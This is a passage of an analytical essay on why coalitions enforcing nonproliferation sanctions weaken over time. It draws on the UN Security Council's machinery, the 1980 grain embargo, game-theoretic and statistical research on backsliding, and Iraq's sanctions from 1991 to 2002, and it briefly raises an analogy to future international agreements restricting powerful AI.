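# How coalitions enforcing nonproliferation sanctions weaken over time: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the question of AI

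## What a sanctions coalition is and how it is supposed to hold together

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments use to put pressure on another state. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) calls the state or coalition that applies the pressure the *sender* and the state under pressure the *target*. In August 1990, for example, the United States and its partners were senders and Iraq was the target. A large campaign usually has one primary sender, which leads, and several secondary senders, which join. Nonproliferation sanctions aim to stop a target from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them. The campaigns against Iraq (1990–2003), Iran (since 1996) and North Korea (since 2006) all lasted long enough for some governments that had joined to stop supporting them.

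An international agreement to restrict the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems would likewise ask many countries to give up something valuable for years and to penalise any that refused. Would AI's commercial and strategic value make enforcement of such an agreement weaken sooner than enforcement of these sanctions did, or later?

### Why a sender needs partners

A sanctioned country that loses one supplier looks for another. If American firms stop selling it machine tools while German, Japanese and Chinese firms keep selling, the country pays somewhat more for its machines and the American firms lose the business. The last remaining supplier can charge extra because it has no competitors.

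A sender can manage alone only where it controls something that nobody else can provide. Drezner describes one such case. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and made them conditional on a freeze of new settlements, and in August 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to the freeze. No third country could issue an American guarantee. Oil is different, since it has many buyers. When the UN Security Council voted on 6 August 1990 to cut off trade with Iraq, which had just invaded Kuwait, all of Iraq's major trading partners went along. Drezner puts the damage at roughly half of Iraq's pre-war national product, far more than any other sanctions of the century had inflicted. (Iraq stayed in Kuwait all the same, until an American-led coalition drove it out by force.)

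Partners also have to stay in the coalition. *In Hindsight* (2023), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, separates three purposes of sanctions, which are to coerce a target into changing its policy, to constrain what it can do, and to signal disapproval. It cites a study by Thomas Biersteker, Marcos Tourinho and Sue Eckert, which found that UN sanctions succeeded at coercion 10 percent of the time and at constraint 27 percent of the time. Constraint is the more modest aim, but it requires more patience from a coalition, because a measure such as an embargo on centrifuge parts slows a weapons programme only for as long as the suppliers keep to it.

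### The machinery of the United Nations

The United Nations Charter allows the Security Council to impose sanctions that bind nearly every country. Under Chapter VII, the Council may decide that a situation threatens the peace and then, under Article 41, order a complete or partial halt to economic relations with the state responsible. Such a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. An abstention by a permanent member does not block it (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the decision, including those that had no vote. During the Cold War the Council imposed mandatory sanctions only twice, on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. By late 2023 it had 14 sanctions regimes in force.

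Each regime has its own committee, on which all 15 Council members sit. The committee rules on requests for exemptions and keeps the list of people and companies whose assets states must freeze. It works by consensus, and Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) explains that this gives an elected member such as Denmark the same power to block as the United States. For much of the committee's business, the chair circulates a proposal, which passes unless a member objects within a set number of days. This is quick when members broadly agree, but a single objection is enough to stop a new name from going on the list.

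Most committees also have a panel of experts, independent investigators who report on breaches. According to UN News' *UN sanctions*, a panel usually has five to eight members, whom the Secretary-General appoints. The Council first used such a panel in 1999, for its sanctions on parts of Angola. Panels can name the ships, banks and officials involved in a breach, which makes them unwelcome to governments with something to hide. In May 2023 the panel for the Central African Republic reported that Russia had transferred weapons and aircraft there without notifying the committee as required. In August Russia put a six-month hold on appointments to the panel, which then stopped functioning.

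National governments have to do everything else, because the UN has no customs service, bank supervisors or court in which to try a smuggler. Article 48 leaves it to the members to carry out the Council's decisions "directly". Each member has to write the sanctions into its own law, tell its customs officers what to look for, make its banks screen payments and prosecute those who break the rules. Each government largely decides for itself how hard to try.

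Complying with sanctions costs some states more than others. A *frontline state* is a neighbour or close trading partner of the target that loses most by complying. Jordan, which bought most of its oil from Iraq in 1990, is the standard example. Article 50 gives such a state the right to consult the Council about its economic problems, but no right to compensation.

A powerful sender may also act without relying on other governments by imposing *secondary sanctions*, which penalize foreign firms for dealing with the target. In 2012, for instance, the US Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system for doing business with Iranian banks. Such penalties frighten more firms than are punished, and this fear can lead to *over-compliance*, in which banks and companies refuse trade that the sanctions allow. For example, a European bank might turn down a payment for medicine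 bound for Iran because the profit is small and a mistake could be ruinous.

### The reverse veto

The Council needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members to impose sanctions, and it usually needs the same to end them. According to Galbraith, the Council has almost always either given a resolution a fixed expiry date or left its end unspecified. Sanctions without an expiry date continue until the Council passes another resolution to lift them, which any permanent member can veto. This power of a single permanent member to keep open-ended sanctions in place is called the *reverse veto*.

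Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms for ending the embargo on Iraq, but its wording left room for disagreement, as Sarah Graham-Brown showed in a 1995 article for MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi oil was to lapse once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction and a compensation fund was in place. Paragraph 21, which dealt with exports to Iraq, tied any easing to the government's general "policies and practices" and to all other relevant resolutions. France, Russia and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the conditions in paragraph 22, while the United States and Britain insisted on full compliance with every requirement. Because the sanctions could not change until all five countries were satisfied, the strictest interpretation applied in practice.

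A government that loses such an argument cannot repeal the sanctions, but it can inspect fewer cargoes, prosecute nobody and let its companies sign contracts for when the embargo ends. None of this requires a Security Council vote. The reverse veto therefore keeps the sanctions legally in force but does not make governments comply with them. It may well reduce compliance, because a government that wants to leave has no lawful way to do so. Galbraith notes that members are wary of letting a resolution pass because it is hard to undo.

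An expiry date turns the veto round. The UN sanctions on Mali needed periodic renewal. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal, then proposed a version without the panel of experts, which failed to win enough votes, and the whole regime ended. (The snapback procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was an attempt at a third design, in which lifted sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them off.)

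The sanctions on North Korea and Iran have no expiry date, but the Security Council has to renew the mandates of the panels of experts that investigate violations. A permanent member that dislikes the sanctions cannot lift them on its own, but it can end a panel by vetoing the renewal. Russia ended the North Korea panel this way in March 2024, and Russia and China together ended the Iran panel in September 2026.

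### Four things that can erode

People who say that a sanctions regime is "collapsing" may be referring to any of four things: votes in the Council, monitoring, enforcement by states, or actual trade with the target. These do not change together, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Votes are the easiest to follow because they are public and dated. In the first ten months of 2023, the Council voted on 12 draft resolutions on sanctions, and only six passed unanimously. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the sanctions on North Korea, the first veto of a North Korea sanctions resolution. But the existing sanctions did not change, and both countries were still bound by them.

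Monitoring can end while the sanctions remain law, and Iran is the extreme case. The return of UN sanctions in September 2025 also revived the sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts, but the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* that the Secretary-General's proposed members were never approved. The panel's mandate then expired after Russia and China vetoed an extension that 11 Council members had voted for. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who should chair its committees in 2026. By August that deadlock had lasted eight months, a record, according to Massoud (2026) in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. Trade with the target does not automatically rise when monitoring ends, but outsiders lose an impartial way of telling whether it has risen.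 They have to rely instead on intelligence agencies, commercial ship-tracking firms and governments that are parties to the dispute.

Enforcement by states may weaken openly or quietly. *Backsliding* is open weakening, in which a government that joined the sanctions relaxes or abandons them. Russia voted for the UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, but its delegation now maintains that they no longer have any legal basis, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Quiet weakening is much harder to detect. A customs service that moves its inspectors to other work makes no announcement, and a drop in seizures could mean less smuggling or less searching. *Enforcement fatigue*, the decline over time in senders' willingness to bear the costs, often has to be inferred from signs like these.

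Sanctions are meant to stop trade, but the level of trade can differ from what government policy intends. Over-compliance pushes it below what the law allows, while *sanctions busting*, which is trade with the target that breaks or undercuts the sanctions, pushes it above. Firms do this for profit, sometimes against the wishes of their own governments, and states do it for their own reasons. Several Council members, for example, accuse Russia of taking North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, in breach of resolutions that Russia itself supported. A rise in trade may therefore mean that a government has given up on the sanctions, or only that smugglers have become better at evading them.

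### The three campaigns in outline

Some of the dates below are matters of judgement, especially those for the first open break. For Iraq, the date marks a public split over whether to lift the embargo, which France was still observing. For Iran, it marks 2018, when the United States, the primary sender, broke with its partners by leaving the nuclear deal and restoring its own sanctions. The Council had already lifted most UN sanctions by agreement under that deal.

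On North Korea today, Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026) describes a sharply divided Council and a monitoring team that 11 countries set up outside the UN. The legal regime still operates, and on 13 November 2026 the Council's sanctions committee amended an entry on its sanctions list, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). On Iran, the latest American move is a proposal for a new multilateral monitoring body, reported on 1 October in Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

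| | Iraq | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 1990: the Council bans trade after the invasion of Kuwait | 1996: a US law threatens foreign investors in Iranian oil and gas. December 2006: first UN sanctions | October 2006: first UN sanctions, after a nuclear test |
| Peak of cooperation | 1990–1991: all major trading partners comply | 2010–2015: the widest UN sanctions, then a European oil embargo | 2016–2017: unanimous votes for ever wider bans on trade |
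| First open break | January 1995: France resumes low-level diplomatic relations with Baghdad amid the dispute over lifting the oil embargo | May 2018: the US leaves the nuclear deal and restores its own sanctions over European objections | May 2022: China and Russia veto tighter sanctions |
| Present state | Trade sanctions ended in May 2003, after the US-led invasion; a small residual regime was still in force in 2023 | UN sanctions back since September 2025; Russia and China deny that they are valid; no panel of experts | UN sanctions in force; no panel since April 2024; 11 countries monitor from outside the UN |

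## Why members leave: the 1980 grain embargo and the research on backsliding

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter cut American grain sales to the Soviet Union on 4 January 1980. Although the embargo had nothing to do with weapons programmes, its coalition formed, weakened and dissolved in less than sixteen months, and trade figures show who sold what.

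### The grain embargo, January 1980 to April 1981

The Soviet Union harvested 179 million tons of grain in 1979, down from 237 million the year before. That October, the United States agreed to sell it up to 25 million tons of wheat and corn over the next twelve months. Carter honoured the 8 million tons that an older agreement guaranteed and blocked the other 17 million. Rival exporters could easily replace the blocked grain, so on 12 January officials from Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Economic Community met in Washington and discussed a pledge not to do so.

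Accounts differ on whether Argentina ever joined the embargo. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) reports that it joined reluctantly, believing that the others meant to keep their word, and pulled out days later when the Soviets offered 25 percent above the market price. *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR* (Cochrane 1980), an appraisal from that autumn, records that Argentina dissented at the meeting. If Cochrane is right, Argentina did not backslide, because it had never joined, though the effect on the other exporters was much the same. Money may not have been the only motive, since *From Condemnation to Conformity* (Gilbert) links the refusal to Argentine anger over Carter's human rights sanctions. In April 1980 Argentina signed a five-year contract with Moscow.

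Australia and then Canada began to sell more. Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist whom Drezner quotes, concluded that Argentina's commercial success led each of them to reconsider its pledge. In June the US government told American grain companies that they could sell foreign grain to the Soviets through their affiliates abroad. A report by the U.S. International Trade Commission gives Soviet grain imports by supplier, in millions of tons per calendar year:

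| Supplier | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Australia | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Argentina | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| All others | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 27.9 | 38.2 |

American grain sales to the Soviet Union fell by 11 million tons in 1980, but total Soviet grain imports still rose. The embargo had some effect, because the Soviets wanted far more grain than usual after a bad harvest and could not buy all of it. Cochrane compares the first half of 1980 with official estimates of what the Soviets would have bought without the embargo. They received 12 million tons less from the United States and 6 million tons more from other suppliers, who therefore filled half the gap. Soviet meat output from January to August was 4 percent lower than the year before.

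Cochrane still expected the effect to shrink. Rival exporters were already less willing to limit their sales, more grain would leak through third countries, and if the embargo lasted, farmers elsewhere would replace American supplies by expanding their capacity, which does not disappear when an embargo ends.

The embargo was also losing support in the United States. The price of corn in Chicago fell from $2.63 to $2.30 a bushel in the week after the announcement but was back above its old level by 5 February. The government had reduced the harm by taking over exporters' Soviet contracts, worth about $2.6 billion, and reselling them at a loss of $475 million. Wheat prices, however, stayed weak for most of the year, and opinion in the Midwest turned against the embargo in early spring. Ronald Reagan campaigned on a promise to end it and did so on 24 April 1981, which meant that the primary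 sender had abandoned the embargo too. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1981), he complained that farmers had been "unfairly singled out to bear the burden of this ineffective national policy". *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies* (Gutman) reports that he acted against the advice of the Secretary of State, and that NATO's secretary-general said in public that the decision had weakened the American position.

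The embargo's effects continued after that, and they show how a failed embargo can make the next one more expensive. The American share of Soviet wheat and coarse grain imports fell from 74 percent in the crop year before the embargo to 19 percent in 1982/83. Canada obtained a contract for at least 25 million tons over five years, which its government backed with a billion Canadian dollars in credit guarantees. Congress passed a law in 1981 that entitles farmers to compensation if a president again singles out one country for an embargo. When the two governments negotiated a new grain agreement in 1983, the Soviets insisted on dropping a clause that had let the United States halt sales in times of shortage.

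### The temptation to trade

The exporters were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?* models this as a game between two states that can each impose sanctions. A state that imposes them bears a cost *c* and gives the other a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If both impose sanctions, each ends up with *b − c*. If neither does, each gets nothing. If only one does, it is left with *−c* and the state that keeps trading gets *b*. Trading leaves a state better off by *c* whatever its partner does, so both trade and get nothing.

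The temptation to leave also grows as the coalition becomes more effective, because a country that keeps selling faces less competition. Suppose two firms with equal costs share a market in which demand falls steadily as the price rises, and each chooses how much to sell. In the textbook solution, if one firm withdraws, the other's profit rises to 2.25 times its previous level. The Soviet offer to pay 25 percent above the market price was a premium of this kind. Drezner adds that a large coalition is harder to monitor and that each secondary sender matters less to it, which makes cheating safer and easier to excuse.

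Coalitions do not fall apart immediately, partly because each state gains more from imposing sanctions when more states impose them. Drezner takes this point from the political scientist Lisa Martin, whose 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation* treats it as a *contagion effect*. Contagion helps a coalition grow, but it can also speed up its collapse. Governments whose own support for sanctions is, in Drezner's phrase, "wafer-thin" may join because everyone else is joining, and a single departure may then be enough to make many others leave quickly.

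A simple condition brings the premium for defecting and the contagion effect together. A member stays as long as

Δp × V + S + F > G

*V* is the value of success to that member, and Δp is how much its participation raises the chance of success, so their product is the expected security benefit of taking part. *S* stands for *side payments*, such as money, debt relief or a tolerated exception, that a state receives to keep it in the coalition. *F* is the expected loss from the penalties it avoids by staying. *G* is what it would gain by trading with the target. All of these cover the same period, say one year.

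A hypothetical example shows how one country's departure can cause another's. A country that makes machine tools values ending a neighbour's weapons programme at $10 billion. Its participation in sanctions raises their chance of success from 30 to 40 percent, so taking part is worth $1 billion to it. It could earn $0.8 billion by selling to the neighbour, so it stays without being paid. Then a bigger supplier leaves. The sanctions now have an 8 percent chance of working without the country and a 10 percent chance with it, so its participation is worth only $0.2 billion. Its possible profit also falls, to $0.6 billion, because the bigger supplier now competes for the sales. The profit is still more than its participation is worth, so the country leaves. To keep it in the coalition, the primary sender would have to offer aid or threaten penalties worth more than $0.4 billion in total, such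 as $0.3 billion in aid and a penalty with an expected cost of $0.2 billion.

In this example, the country left because the benefit of staying fell by four fifths while the premium for leaving fell by only a quarter. With other numbers it would have stayed. Contagion is a tendency, and its strength depends on how much the remaining members can still achieve.

Every term changes over time. Drezner expects domestic pressure to build, first from the industries that used to sell to the target, and then from opposition parties, which can point out that years of sanctions have not changed the target. Smuggling adds to the pressure because it enriches people outside the government's control and gives the government a reason to legalize the trade and tax it. Side payments have to be renewed. A forbidden good that becomes more valuable every year, as AI may, raises *G* even if nothing else changes.

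A coalition can lower *G* from the beginning by exempting some trade. Wei (2023) notes in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* that when the United States and its allies sanctioned Russia in 2022, they initially exempted Belgium's imports of Russian diamonds, France's imports of uranium and Italy's exports of luxury goods. Exemptions give members less reason to leave, but they also reduce the pressure on the target. Wei models the primary sender's side of this bargain and finds that the sender is less willing to form a coalition with states whose foreign policy differs from its own, and more willing when a partner would add a lot of pressure. The partner that would add the most pressure may be the target's main supplier, which also has the most to gain by leaving.

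### Repetition and reputation

The one-off game predicts that nobody ever imposes sanctions together, which is plainly false. Walentek looks for the explanation in the fact that governments deal with each other again and again. Let *w* be the probability that two states will face another such decision. If each will cooperate only as long as the other does, a state that defects collects *b* once and nothing afterwards, while a state that cooperates collects *b − c* now and in every later round, which adds up to *(b − c)/(1 − w)*. Cooperating is at least as good when

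w ≥ c/b

If sanctions cost a state 2 and its partner's sanctions are worth 5 to it, the chance of another round, *w*, has to be at least 40 percent for cooperation to last. If the cost rises to 4, the chance has to be at least 80 percent. Reputation can also sustain cooperation between states that may never meet again. In that version of the model, the probability that a state knows how its partner has treated others replaces *w*, and the condition is otherwise the same.

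Walentek tests this on a large dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). States with a record of complying with sanctions were more likely to take part in multilateral ones, and so were states that had spent more years in the organisation coordinating them. This is evidence about how coalitions form, and it does not show that a government with a good reputation at the start will still be enforcing the sanctions ten years later. The model gives some reason to expect that, since a state with a reputation to protect loses more by leaving.

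### Drezner's test of backsliding

By 2000, at least four statistical studies had found that successful sanctions episodes had the least cooperation, although governments and many scholars had assumed that sanctions work better with more partners. Drezner tested three possible reasons using Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott's dataset of episodes from 1914 to 1990. The main regressions grade cooperation on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the 110 observations, 61 had no cooperation, 24 had minor, 15 modest and only 10 significant cooperation. Where cooperation was significant, the senders together accounted for 56 percent of the target's trade, compared with 18 percent where the primary sender acted alone. An international organisation called for or enforced the sanctions in 24 of the relevant episodes.

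Drezner found no statistically significant link between cooperation among senders and any of three factors: a territorial dispute, already hostile relations and long-lasting sanctions. Cooperation should be more common in all three cases if senders look for partners mainly in disputes so serious that the target would never give in anyway.

Another possibility is that coalitions struggle to compromise because they form around a principle, which is what governments with different interests can most easily agree on. Late in 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands, and the coalition had to refuse because it had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty. If this were the general problem, appeals to violated sovereignty should attract the support of international organisations and lead to longer episodes. Such appeals were associated with more support, but not significantly, even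 in the simplest comparison (p = 0.066). They were also associated with slightly shorter episodes, again not significantly.

That left enforcement, which can fail through sanctions busting by firms or backsliding by governments. Sanctions busting did not cancel the damage to the target. Even where no organisation was involved, the average cost to the target rose from about 1 percent of its national product with no cooperation to 3.3 percent with significant cooperation. If sanctions busting were to blame, cooperation without an organisation to monitor it should have hurt the target no more than unilateral sanctions do.

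If coalitions backslide, by contrast, a target that expects an ad hoc coalition, one with no organisation behind it, to break up has a reason to wait. It should concede less to such a coalition than to a single determined sender, and more to a coalition that an organisation holds together. The regressions fit this prediction. The coefficient on cooperation was −0.557 for the success of the sanctions and −0.594 for the size of the target's concessions, both significant at the 1 percent level. For "institutionalised cooperation", which counts the cooperation score only where an organisation supported the sanctions, the coefficients were 0.779 for success (p = 0.065, just short of the usual threshold) and 0.915 for concessions (significant at 5 percent).

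These numbers are shifts along an underlying scale, not percentages, and the regression converts them into the chances of a worse or better outcome. Without an organisation, each step up in cooperation made success and large concessions less likely, for a given amount of economic damage. With an organisation, the two coefficients add up to 0.222 for success and 0.321 for concessions, so each step up made both outcomes more likely.

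Drezner concludes that an ad hoc coalition does worse than a single sender and that an organised coalition does better. The evidence is stronger for the claim about ad hoc coalitions. The regressions also contain a separate term for an organisation's support, and it is negative (−1.280 and −1.396), though too imprecise to tell apart from zero. When all the terms are added up at the highest level of cooperation, an organised coalition comes out far ahead of an ad hoc one but only a little ahead of a single sender that does the same economic damage. (A large coalition normally does more damage, which is a further point in its favour.)

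Drezner suggests that an organisation can keep members in a coalition by channelling side payments, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Its regular meetings let members reassure each other that nobody is about to leave. Leaving also becomes less attractive, because a state that walks out damages an institution it may need for other purposes. Finally, the organisation gives a government an answer to its own exporters and other domestic critics. In 1993–94, for example, Japan did not want to impose sanctions on North Korea without UN backing, partly because Japanese political parties had embarrassing financial ties to an association of Korean residents. A UN decision would have made the domestic consequences easier to face. Drezner puts little faith in punishing states that leave. A coalition has good reason to threaten punishment, but once a member has left, carrying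 out the threat loses the others more trade and may not bring that member back.

This data doesn't show whether members left a coalition. The cooperation score records only what states committed to at the start, so a coalition that collapsed after a month gets the same score as one that held for a decade. Even the grain embargo scores fairly high. Drezner infers backsliding from the small concessions that targets made and from the failure of the rival explanations, but something else could produce the same pattern. For instance, organisations may mostly endorse sanctions on which their members already firmly agree, in which case that agreement, rather than the organisation, would keep the coalition together. Ten cases of significant cooperation are also very few to divide between organised and ad hoc coalitions.

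### What newer data changes

Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan repeated the comparison in 2009 with the TIES data, which then held 888 cases, and got the opposite overall result, with multilateral sanctions working more often than unilateral ones. The finding held when the dataset grew to 1,412 cases. According to Poliscidata's *New Data Suggests Multilateral Sanctions Often Outperform Unilateral Ones*, the size of the advantage depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved.

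The number of issues matters because members of a coalition rarely care about all of its demands equally. With a single demand they have little to argue over, but if there are several, the target can satisfy some members and not others, and the satisfied members see no reason to keep enforcing the sanctions. On this theory, a coalition with many demands needs an institution to hold it together. The resolution that set the terms for ending the embargo on Iraq covered weapons, compensation and the government's general conduct, so one would expect that coalition to have trouble staying together. But Walentek warns that Bapat and Morgan had rather few multilateral cases with several issues, so a few coding errors could have affected this part of the result.

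The newer and larger dataset deserves more weight than the older one on the average effect of having partners. It weakens Drezner's argument about organisations much less, since Bapat and Morgan also find that institutions matter. Neither study measures how durable coalitions are. TIES includes threats as well as imposed sanctions, and when a threat succeeds, the coalition's ability to maintain sanctions is never tested.

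### How long sanctions last and how they end

Most sanctions do not last long enough for fatigue to become the main problem. In Drezner's data, updated to 1995, the average episode lasted about five years, 70 percent lasted less than five, and the most common length was under a year. A table in Cato Unbound, an online journal, gives an average of 4.4 years for successes and 8.5 years for failures. Easy targets give in early, so the long episodes mostly involve targets that were always going to resist. The difference therefore does not prove that sanctions stop working after five years, though a coalition in its ninth year is probably facing one of these resistant targets.

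In Drezner's regression on duration, the clearest predictor of a long episode was hostility between sender and target before the sanctions began. Neither the level of cooperation nor the support of an organisation had a significant effect. This result is hard to interpret, because an organisation that keeps members in the coalition might lengthen an episode by preventing an early collapse or shorten it by persuading the target to give in. The regression also counts an episode as lasting until a sender lifts its sanctions, which can be long after it has stopped enforcing them.

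Senders sometimes keep sanctions that they no longer expect to work. In January 1981, about two weeks before leaving office, the Carter administration extended the grain embargo for another year. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. extends embargo* reported that administration officials admitted the step was mostly symbolic. Walentek describes research by Taehee Whang on the approval ratings of American presidents from 1948 to 1999, which found that imposing sanctions raised a president's support at home whatever the sanctions achieved. If that is right, a primary sender may have reasons to continue that its partners do not share, especially where the partners do more of the trade. The grain embargo shows that domestic politics can also give a primary sender reasons to stop, since the voters who mattered most to Reagan were losing sales.

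### The puzzle for the three campaigns

The coalitions sanctioning Iraq, Iran and North Korea all weakened, even though they had the Security Council backing that, by Drezner's reasoning, should have prevented backsliding. In Iran's case, the Council backed the campaign for only part of the time. Within five years, France was arguing for an end to the oil embargo on Iraq. The United States broke with its partners over Iran in 2018, and Russia ended the monitoring of North Korea sanctions that it had voted for.

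Organisations may only delay backsliding, and the average episode in the dataset, at five years, may be too short to show this. The embargo on Iraq lasted almost thirteen years, and the UN sanctions on North Korea have lasted twenty. Alternatively, the protection may depend on members valuing the organisation more than the trade, which is more plausible for Japan in 1994 than for Russia in 2024.

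A government can also leave a sanctions coalition without announcing it. Drezner's backslider announces a change of policy and damages its reputation by doing so. Because of the reverse veto, a government that has lost patience with open-ended UN sanctions gains little by announcing anything and can simply enforce them less. A Council mandate would then prevent announced departures, which researchers can count, without stopping governments from quietly reducing enforcement.

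## Iraq, 1991–2003: how France, Russia and China moved away from enforcement

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council decided that the embargo on Iraqi oil would end only once Iraq had disarmed. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and left the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most governments agreed that Iraq had broken important rules and expected the work to be quick, as the political scientist Marc Lynch recalled in a 2000 MERIP article. The embargo lasted another twelve years. France, Russia and China never formally left the coalition, but by 1994 they were dissenting from American policy, and in 1997 they abstained when the United States and Britain proposed new penalties.

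### The first disagreements, 1994–1997

The Council reviewed the sanctions every 60 days, and in March 1994 a review ended for the first time without an agreed statement. A few months earlier, Iraq had decided to press for a complete end to the embargo instead of the limited oil sales the Council had offered. Graham-Brown's MERIP article reports that France and Russia, generally with Chinese support, encouraged Iraq in this. Both countries were soon discussing terms for exploring new oil fields in southern Iraq. When Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait that October, the French defence minister publicly rejected the American case for military action.

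Russia had the most money to recover. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of a UN-appointed inquiry led by the American banker Paul Volcker, cites an August 2000 letter in which Russia's foreign minister put trade with Iraq in the late 1980s at about $2 billion a year, Iraq's debt to Russia at more than $7.8 billion, and Russia's losses from the sanctions at more than $22.7 billion. The minister had an incentive to overstate the losses. The debt gave Russia a reason to want the sanctions lifted that an ordinary exporter did not have, because Iraq was unlikely to repay Russia until it could sell oil freely.

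Events sometimes reunited the coalition. In the summer of 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and revealed how systematically Iraq had deceived the inspectors, which made it harder to argue that Iraq had nearly disarmed. But the effect was temporary. In September 1996 the United States bombed targets in southern Iraq after Iraqi forces moved into Kurdish areas in the north. France and Russia denounced the strikes, Turkey refused the use of its airbases, and even Kuwait offered no support.

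In October 1997 the Council passed Resolution 1134, which threatened a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed the inspectors. Ten members voted for it, and China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a section of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report, records the reasons Russia and France gave. Russia complained that the draft ignored an IAEA report on the nuclear programme, an issue it thought the Council could consider closed. France wanted to preserve unity in the Council and thought that UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, deserved some encouragement.

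Six days later Iraq barred Americans from the inspection teams, and in its letter to the Council it cited the resolution as proof of American pressure. On 12 November all 15 members voted to impose the travel ban, so Iraq was mistaken if it had read the abstentions as protection. France, Russia and China disagreed with the United States about how much Iraq still had to do, but they were not yet willing to defend open defiance.

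### UNSCOM and the strikes of December 1998

The next confrontation was over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces. Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated an agreement in Baghdad in February 1998, and the Council endorsed it unanimously. The United States then claimed that the endorsement allowed it to use force without asking the Council again, but every other member except Britain disagreed.

American support for the inspectors was less steady than these claims suggest. Scott Ritter, an American who led UNSCOM's search for concealed weapons, resigned in August 1998 and accused the Council of refusing to enforce its own resolutions. Arms Control Today's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation* relays a Washington Post report that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and other senior officials had contacted Butler at least six times since November 1997 to prevent planned inspections.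 Albright acknowledged discussing "timing and tactics" but denied telling Butler how to do his job. Each time Iraq blocked an inspection, Washington had to choose between bombing and backing down, and by that autumn it was trying to pass responsibility to the Council, above all to France, Russia and China. If the Post's account is right, the main country behind the sanctions was also tiring of enforcing them.

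Iraq had frozen cooperation in August and ended it that autumn, just as the Council was moving towards a general sanctions review, which Iraq's supporters wanted. This bewildered French and Russian officials. Another unanimous resolution led Iraq to back down in November. In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating and withdrew his inspectors without consulting the Council. American and British planes began four days of strikes on 16 December, while the Council was discussing his report.

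The day after the December 1998 air strikes on Iraq ended, President Jacques Chirac called for a prompt end to the oil embargo, according to *Now U.N. Is Left to Ponder* (Crossette, 1998). He still wanted outsiders to monitor Iraq's weapons and supervise some of its spending. Russia formally demanded Butler's dismissal. In January 1999, UN officials leaked that UNSCOM had shared secret information with American intelligence, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts. IPS's *Council Rift on Iraq Is Hard to Heal* (1999) reports that Butler knew of this, whereas Annan said he had no evidence that Butler had cooperated in spying. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, which had no UN weapons inspections until November 2002, apart from limited IAEA visits to declared nuclear sites.

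### From rival drafts to narrower controls, 1999–2002

Two proposals for restarting inspections circulated in 1999, and both offered Iraq relief from sanctions. Clawson (1999), in *Why a New Security Council Resolution about Iraq?*, shows that they gave different countries the deciding veto. The Russian-French draft would have phased out the sanctions automatically, and stopping the process would have required a new resolution, which Russia, France or China could veto. The British-Dutch draft would have suspended the sanctions for 120 days at a time, so an American veto of a renewal could bring them back.

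Resolution 1284 of December 1999 kept the 120-day suspensions, replaced UNSCOM with a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales. Eleven members voted for it, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* recounts that the French ambassador objected in the debate that Iraq was supposed to readmit inspectors without knowing what controls would follow a suspension. The American representative replied that if Iraq complied, the Council "can decide" whether to recognise that compliance, and added that compliance was highly unlikely while Saddam Hussein remained in power.

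China, France and Russia could each have vetoed the resolution, but a veto would have kept the old terms in force, including the ceiling on oil sales. Abstaining let more Iraqi oil reach the market without committing them to enforce the new inspections. Iraq rejected the resolution and kept the inspectors out for nearly three more years.

The open challenge to the embargo came through passenger flights. In September 2000 a French plane flew to Baghdad after France had notified the sanctions committee but before the committee had approved the flight. Russian planes and a Jordanian one also flew there that month. France and Russia held that the UN resolutions did not forbid passenger flights, while the United States and Britain insisted that the committee had to approve them. The flights brought Iraq little economic relief, but they showed other governments that they could ignore the stricter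 interpretation without consequences.

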